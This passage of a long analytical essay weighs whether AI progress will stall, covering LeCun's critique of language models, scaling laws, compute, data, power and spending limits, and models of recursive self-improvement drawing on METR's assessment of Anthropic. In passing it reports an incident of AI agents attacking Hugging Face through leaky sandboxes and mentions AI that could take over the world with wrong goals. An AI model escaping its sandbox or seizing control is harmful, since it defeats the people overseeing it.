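The comparison mixes up learning from nothing with learning something new. A language model needs trillions of words before it can do anything useful, but after that it can often learn a new task from very little material. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The steep rise in scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles during 2026 suggests that the newest systems can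 also learn some unfamiliar things quickly, at least in small artificial worlds.

LeCun's own figures weaken the claim that people learn from far less data than machines do. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, based on 16,000 waking hours at about two million bytes a second. That is slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large language model. By 16, the teenager has seen several times as much, and evolution has also given her a brain suited to moving through space.

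### A model of the physical world

LeCun instead uses those figures to argue that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions would cause. He proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows a glass sliding off a table. A program that predicts every pixel has to predict the position of every splinter and reflection. A JEPA system turns the scene into a compressed description and predicts the next description, so it can predict that the glass will break without predicting the details. PPC Land reports that the prediction errors of such systems rise sharply when objects in a video violate basic physics.

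Counting bytes probably exaggerates the value of sight. Most of what the eyes take in barely changes from one moment to the next, and children who are born blind grow up intelligent. But LeCun is right that AI is weaker in the physical world than in text. At the 2025 seminar he asked where his domestic robot and his "Level-5" car were. A Level-5 car can drive itself anywhere a person can. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. AAAI's report said that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks.

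The same report also said that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one, and that many of the necessary components might already exist. Much cognitive work, such as programming, accounting or mathematics, involves little contact with physical objects, so a system could greatly outperform people at nearly all of it even if it could not do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

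### If language models are a dead end

If LeCun is completely right about language models, superintelligence would require another method, and he is trying to develop one. Observer reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. LeCun told the June conference that the company's approach could lead to systems that plan, reason and go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". Roitblat, too, writes that future inventions may make general intelligence achievable.

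Nobody can predict how long it would take to discover a new method, and AI researchers have been too optimistic before. But they would not have to start from scratch, because the same chips and data centres could train many other kinds of neural network. The companies that own them would have a strong reason to switch if a rival's method worked better.

AI companies may not need to switch methods completely. They already train language models on images as well as text, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and developers adjust it towards what scores well. They also connect the models to programs that run code or check proofs. A proof checker is symbolic AI of the kind Marcus recommends. He could be right that neural networks alone will never be enough, and the companies he criticises could still reach AGI by adding the missing parts one at a time.

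LeCun's confidence about safety does not depend on AI progress stalling either. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable. His view assumes that engineers can control AI well, and this would have to remain true for the more intelligent systems he hopes to build himself.

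## Whether compute, data, power and money will run out

Even if present methods could in principle reach human level, AI companies might run out of resources first. Each generation of models has used far more compute than the last, as well as more text, electricity and money, and none of these can keep growing at recent rates forever.

### What scaling laws measure

A scaling law is a fitted formula that says how a model's error falls as compute, model size or data grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the best-known ones. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable values) and measured each model's error on text it had not seen. As long as they divided the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the error L followed

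L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula fitted well while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold.

With such a small exponent, doubling compute cuts the error by only 3.4%, and multiplying compute by ten cuts it by 11%. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply compute by 2²⁰, or about a million. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, calls this a poor return in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that companies had already achieved one halving, that another would take a million times more compute, and that a further one after that was "probably" out of reach.

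How bad this is depends on what the error measures. The error, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In Ord's example, the error halves from 6 to 3, which raises the typical probability of the right token twentyfold, from e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, to e⁻³, or about 5%.

Nor can the error fall to zero, because nobody can predict every word of a novel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law with a floor,

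L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

and treats it as a local fit, not a universal theorem. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a new model lowers the error from 2.0 to 1.85. The total has fallen by only 7.5%, but half of the avoidable error has gone. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the better measure, and that a small fall in it could mean a large gain in quality.

More importantly, the formula does not show what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but does not show which inventions produced it. The formula measures only how well a model predicts text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks.

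Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their formulas contradicted each other beyond roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models would stop improving at that point. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times as much, and the model was clearly better than those before it.

### The case for exhaustion

Besides training larger models on more text, developers now use compute for reinforcement learning and for letting a trained model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Ord thinks both methods need a lot of compute for the progress they bring.

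His estimate for reinforcement learning comes from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, sets out his calculation. Giving o1 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that evidence, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

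Companies could ignore this at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Say that the rest of a model's training costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. The next tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and the one after that to $1.1 billion. (The figures are invented.)

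Epoch AI replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts contain few points, and methods have probably improved since. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common older one.

Longer reasoning has a different drawback, since the user pays for it every time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. He used data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A human software engineer in METR's data costs about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest, but $350 an hour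 at its 50% time horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially. If so, METR's record task lengths increasingly show what is possible regardless of cost, as Formula 1 does for cars. He cautions that his analysis covers only a few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

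In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks scaling will matter perhaps half as much as before, but allows that somebody may find a new way to use compute. He does not predict that progress will stall. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

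*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Progress like that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. This forecast holds only if AI has not reached the crucial capabilities by about 2030 and reinforcement learning turns out mostly to bring out abilities that models already had.

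### Data

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that developers will be training models on roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or possibly slightly earlier if they "overtrain" their models. Overtraining means giving a small model extra text so that it is cheaper to run.

That period has now begun, and the forecast still looks reasonable for text. It matters less now because models no longer learn only from what people have written. A developer can take a working program, delete one function, ask a model to rewrite it, and run the program's tests to check the result. One large program can supply hundreds of these exercises without any new human writing. Developers can also generate synthetic data, which is text produced by other models, and train only on the answers that pass a check. Villalobos and colleagues had named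 synthetic data as a way past the shortage, along with learning from other kinds of data and making better use of each example.

Like error correction, this works well only where a computer can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Ord similarly argues in the discussion thread that reinforcement learning helps with abilities that are easy to check and that AI companies care about, so benchmark scores are now a weaker guide to other abilities than they used to be.

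Epoch AI writes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before, however long they reasoned, including many of METR's tasks. But Epoch agrees with Ord that much of this gain comes from models learning to make good use of longer outputs. A shortage of human text therefore seems more likely to make AI's abilities uneven than to stop their progress.

### Chips and power

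By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running all the chips would take over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with about six in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Even at the lower rate, the amount added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

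The largest single sites have grown faster. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months after August 2024 and had reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, no other site will clearly exceed it until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI then expects new sites to return the record to its earlier trend by about the start of 2028. The pause before then could be mistaken for an end to growth.

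Electricity is probably the hardest of these limits to raise quickly, because new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's research that, if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. A company could spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply, but the sites would need very fast connections between them.

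Memory is another bottleneck. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so a fast processor sits idle if its memory is slow or too small. Only a few companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

There are clear signs that compute is scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the price of renting compute had risen 30% in four months, whereas it had usually fallen by about 30% a year.

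These signs are weak evidence for a stall. Prices rose because customers wanted more AI than the chips could supply, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Better hardware design also helps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6 times.

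The leading developers could also get more compute without any new chips being made. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they outbid everyone else for the rest, they could have three to five times as much, though they could make that gain only once.

### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That is a rise of 77%. The table shows what different growth rates would mean after 2026.

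| Year | 77% growth a year | 30% growth a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

If their spending kept growing at the current rate, four companies would be spending the equivalent of more than a fifth of today's American economy by 2030. They almost certainly won't, so the growth rate has to fall. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

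But the stock of computers can keep growing even if spending stops growing. If the four companies spent $725 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, they would spend $2.9 trillion in total, about two and a half times what they spent in 2025 and 2026 together. If compute also went back to getting 30% cheaper each year, a dollar would buy about four times as much in 2030 as in 2026, and flat spending would add about 40% more computing capacity each year than the year before.

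An actual fall in spending would be more serious. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and funding for AI has collapsed before. Companies need AI revenue to keep rising to justify their spending. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Costs have also grown quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

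Ord explains the spending by arguing that a small technical improvement can be worth a great deal of money. A programmer who is right 99% of the time is much more useful than one who is right 95% of the time. If each model earns enough to fund the next, companies can keep spending until they reach a limit that money cannot remove.

A crash would not destroy what AI companies had already built. When telecommunications companies went bankrupt after 2000, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and others bought them cheaply.

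### Getting more from the same resources

The main reply to the exhaustion argument is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer resources. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest models was growing fourfold each year, while better algorithms each year cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together, these have the same effect as multiplying compute by 12 each year.

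Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, argues for a sixtyfold gain each year. Over two years, a threefold annual gain becomes ninefold, while a sixtyfold gain becomes 3,600-fold. Part of the gap between the estimates arises because the post measures progress in catching up with a level that another model has already reached. This is easier than getting there first, since a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The post also acknowledges that some of its results depend on very few models, and that its data omit many commercial models whose training compute is unknown.

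Ord objects that better algorithms have not changed the exponent relating compute to error, so halving the error still takes a million times more compute. This is true, but if they cut the compute needed to a third every year, that would equal a millionfold increase in compute in less than 13 years, without any more chips.

The prices that users pay have fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* reports much smaller and more uniform declines for models with open licences, so competition and pricing decisions may explain some of the largest declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds very fast declines, but adds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, which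 supports Ord's argument.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord uses a more cautious estimate, that the cost of a given task falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about five million tokens to solve the same share. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a task that costs ten times too much today would become affordable within 12 to 17 months.

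Epoch AI warns that the tests may overstate these savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. The cost declines may also slow as models approach the smallest size that can do the work. Still, the hourly costs Ord describes seem to delay affordable use of a new capability by a year or two rather than prevent it permanently.

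His essay ends with a reason why shortages might not stop AI progress. The human brain learns from far less text than a language model does, so much more efficient learning methods must exist. If companies found one, they could use it immediately in the data centres they already have.

### How far scaling could go by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year. It considered power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed set by unavoidable delays. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, would probably be possible by 2030. Power would be the first constraint, followed by chips.

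So far the estimate has held up fairly well. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of known models, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would take a 400-fold increase. Developers would get there in late 2029 if training compute grew fourfold a year, or in early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new chip capacity. The comparison is rough because companies rarely publish their figures, so larger runs may already have taken place.

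The study was about what is technically possible, but a company might decide that such a run would waste money. A single run also matters less than it did in 2024, because developers now use so much compute after the main training. Progress does not always depend on faster growth in compute. According to Globaia, when METR examined Anthropic's recent speed-up in 2026, it ruled out faster compute growth as the cause.

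### What level each date would imply

Even people who expect a slowdown rarely expect progress to end. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, yet he expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* says that scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI has not arrived by then, its author expects it to take many more years of small efficiency gains.

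If compute stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold each year, progress would continue at a little under half its earlier speed, since ln 3 / ln 12 is about 0.44. It would probably be slower in practice, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

For the stall view, when these inputs run out matters less than what AI can do by then. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of this by measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Todd puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 14 hours for a 50% success rate. (METR's revised figure is nearer 12.) The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months in 2024 and 2025. The table extends both trends from 14 hours, counting 40 hours as a week's work and 2,000 as a year's.

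| Progress stops at the end of | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 weeks | 4 to 5 months |
| 2028 | 11 weeks | 3 years |
| 2030 | over 2 years | nearly 200 years |

Nobody has a way to test an AI system on 200 years of work, so the faster trend cannot stay meaningful for long. The smaller figures also need to be treated with caution. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, and the tasks are mostly software work with clear goals. An AI system would also fail half of its attempts at tasks of these lengths. For 80% success, Todd gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of only one hour.

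Even so, someone who expects these inputs to run out at the end of 2028 should explain why the AI that exists by then would be harmless. On the slower trend, it would succeed about half the time at software projects that take a skilled person nearly three months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, and those chips would keep working even if chip production stopped.

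## Whether AI research by AI will speed up or fade

AI progress also depends on researchers finding better methods, and AI companies are giving more of that work to AI. If AI systems can build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, progress might speed up even while compute and spending grow more slowly. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term only for AI that designs its own successor with no human involvement, which no company claims to have. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in the looser sense, in which AI helps build better AI while people remain in charge.

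An intelligence explosion would be recursive self-improvement in which each gain came faster than the last. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Chollet thought it implausible. Many sceptics reply that improvements get harder to find, so the process will fade. AI can speed up research while research gets harder, and economists have a simple model for working out which effect is stronger.

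### The feedback model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let E be research effort. In the model, A improves at the rate

dA/dt = k · A^(1−b) · E^c,

where k is a constant. The exponent c measures how much extra effort helps, since doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^c. For human teams c is usually below 1, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, a given effort always raises A by the same percentage each year. If b is 1, it adds the same absolute amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage.

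While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The formula then becomes

dA/dt = k′ · A^(1+c−b),

where k′ is another constant, and each doubling of A takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if c/b is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

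When b = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if c is 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if c is 0.7. The table is based on an assumed first doubling time of six months.

| Total improvement in A | c = 1.2 | c = 1 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Million-fold (20 doublings) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 136 years |

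With c = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That is physically impossible, so c/b would have to fall eventually, but the model doesn't predict when. The acceleration also depends on the values of b and c, not just their ratio. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, c/b is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates much more gradually.

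With c = 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 15 years. (The same chips can then do a thousand times as much work, which is not the same as being a thousand times cleverer.) So even if the sceptics are right that the feedback fades, progress would stall only if something else also held it back, such as a ceiling on A.

### Research that keeps getting harder

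Much of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was not growing any faster.

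In the model, what these figures imply for self-improvement depends on how fast results grew compared with effort. When A grows at a steady rate, A^(−b) · E^c must be constant, so c/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, while the effort behind them doubled about every ten, so c/b was about 5. American productivity doubled roughly every 50 years and research effort roughly every 17, so c/b was about a third.

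So the same paper contains one case far above 1 and another far below it. If transistors had been able to do the research themselves, the growing difficulty of shrinking them would not have been enough to prevent an explosion. Other obstacles might have prevented it, such as the more expensive factory that each generation of chips needed.

For AI software, the ratio is uncertain because it depends on poorly known figures. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns once AI had fully automated AI research. Ord cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which means software efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. By a rough calculation, c/b would be about 1.6 if research effort doubled every year over the same period, but about 0.8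 if it doubled every six months. Effort includes both researchers and the compute they use for experiments, and companies publish little about either.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Besides the growing difficulty of research, he cites bottlenecks and physical limits on resources. He also argues that a prediction of such long and rapid growth needs strong evidence, and that its two best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not supplied it.

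He is right that the full claim requires a lot. In the first column of the table, c/b must stay above 1 through ten doublings to reach a thousand-fold improvement, and data from the past few years cannot show that it will. His point is much weaker against the first two or three doublings, which need only conditions close to today's.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but each new version is expected to outscore the previous one by about ten to one.

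### The strength of the loop today

AI currently does only part of the research, so better software adds less to research effort than the model of full automation assumes. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accounts for this by multiplying elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 10% improvement in software adds only 3% to research effort, an elasticity of 0.3, and a 10% increase in effort eventually improves software by 12%, an elasticity of 1.2. The strength of the feedback loop is the product of the two, 0.36.

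If this product is p, an improvement of 1% by human researchers leads to a further improvement of p%, then p²%, and so on. For p below 1, the series adds up to

1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p).

With p = 0.36, each initial gain of 1% therefore grows to about 1.6%. With p = 0.5, it grows to 2%. With p = 1, the total grows without limit, and progress can sustain itself without further help from people.

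By this standard the sceptics have a good case about the present. Naam calculated in September 2026 that the current loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That puts p at 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10% improvement by people would grow to only 11% to 12.5%. He also thinks AI companies may need better AI just to keep up the current pace. This fits the model, in which constant effort yields smaller and smaller percentage gains when b is above 0. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

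Wu also roughly estimates that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. The paper separates narrow abilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI could get very good at improving its own scores without getting much better at anything else. METR's *Notes* provides some evidence of such a gap, reporting that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

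However, we can't infer from a weak loop today how strong it would be after full automation. If c/b is 1.2 and p is now 0.15, better software raises research effort with an elasticity of only 0.125. Full automation would raise that elasticity to 1 and make the loop eight times as strong, an increase within the range Naam says it would need. If c/b is 0.7, the loop would also become much stronger, but p would rise only to 0.7, so the feedback would still fade.

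### Experiments and other weak links

In the simple model, twice as many AI researchers can do twice as much research. But AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. Suppose effort depends equally on researchers and compute, so that E is the square root of their product. If compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises E by only 41%. This halves the effective value of c, from 1.2 to 0.6, and the explosion in the first column of the table becomes a fading loop.

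Whether AI research by AI speeds up or fades depends partly on whether good thinking can replace experiments. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from a decade of data on four AI companies. Researchers could easily substitute for computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of leading models. The question therefore remains open.

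People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that automated researchers could plan experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. That would help, though some methods work in a small model and fail in a large one. Training also takes time, and if a company needs three months to train each new model, its models cannot improve every week, however many researchers it has. But it could still improve the software that runs its current models, or make them cheaper to use.

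Chollet's bottleneck argument applies here, and economists make a similar one about the whole economy. Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, says in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that "weak links will constrain growth everywhere", and gives clinical trials and regulatory approval as examples. He still expects the AI revolution to be about as big as the Industrial Revolution.

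His examples do not apply easily to AI research, which companies can test on their own computers without patients or building permits. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that much of this research is writing software. If so, AI research may speed up long before the rest of the economy does. The same essay says that automated research might only speed up progress with the present kind of AI, or might change the nature of AI itself. In LeCun's view, the first outcome would only bring companies to the limits of language models sooner.

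### Whether more output means faster progress

By its own figures, Anthropic is quickly automating its research. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share is doubtful, but it probably did rise.

When AI takes over part of the research, the remaining work limits the speedup. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. But AI also helps people with the work it does not lead, so the 26% figure leaves out part of its effect.

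In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned against confusing output with progress. They wrote that the number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed by the measures they considered. A company could likewise use AI to run many more experiments and write far more code without making important discoveries any faster.

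Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before they used AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this probably meant individual researchers had become more than twice as productive. To see why someone might think so, suppose a researcher spends half her time on code and half on everything else, and each result needs fixed amounts of both. Even if writing code took no time, she could only double her results, and therefore her code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers find extra code worth having.

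How much the extra code helps depends on how one models research. If results are proportional to the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the results. The gain is smaller if much of the extra code is for ideas that lead nowhere. A reader of Kwa's post made that point about product ideas, saying that their team could now test ideas more quickly but that about the same share turned out to be good. Kwa said that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

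Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not very reliable either. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. One reason may be that they remembered METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

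Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated vary. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (thezvi), extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. An earlier forecast, from Kwa's simple model in February 2026, put 99% automation at about 2032. Todd extrapolates from a steep rise over a short period, and the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

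### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team put in the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. They saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

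Most of the team came to think that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. According to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR found a marked acceleration surprising in itself, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute.

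Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The estimate includes unreleased models, which is why, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

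The result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case 1.9 overstates the change.

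METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this very uncertain. If that figure is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but METR thought other factors besides AI played a large part in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI isn't speeding up research.

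The interviews and internal polls also fit a speed-up, but METR gave the polls little weight. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the company's progress had sped up that much, Anthropic would have made far more than two years' progress in one year. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

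### What a doubled pace implies about feedback

METR's figures suggest a stronger loop than Naam's do. If equal gains on the index correspond to equal percentage gains in A, AI's part of the acceleration multiplies the pace by about 1.7. That assumption should roughly hold when an index rises in a straight line while software and compute grow exponentially. If this speedup lasted, p would have to be about 0.4, since 1 / (1 − 0.42) is about 1.7. That is two to four times the values in Naam's range but still well below 1.

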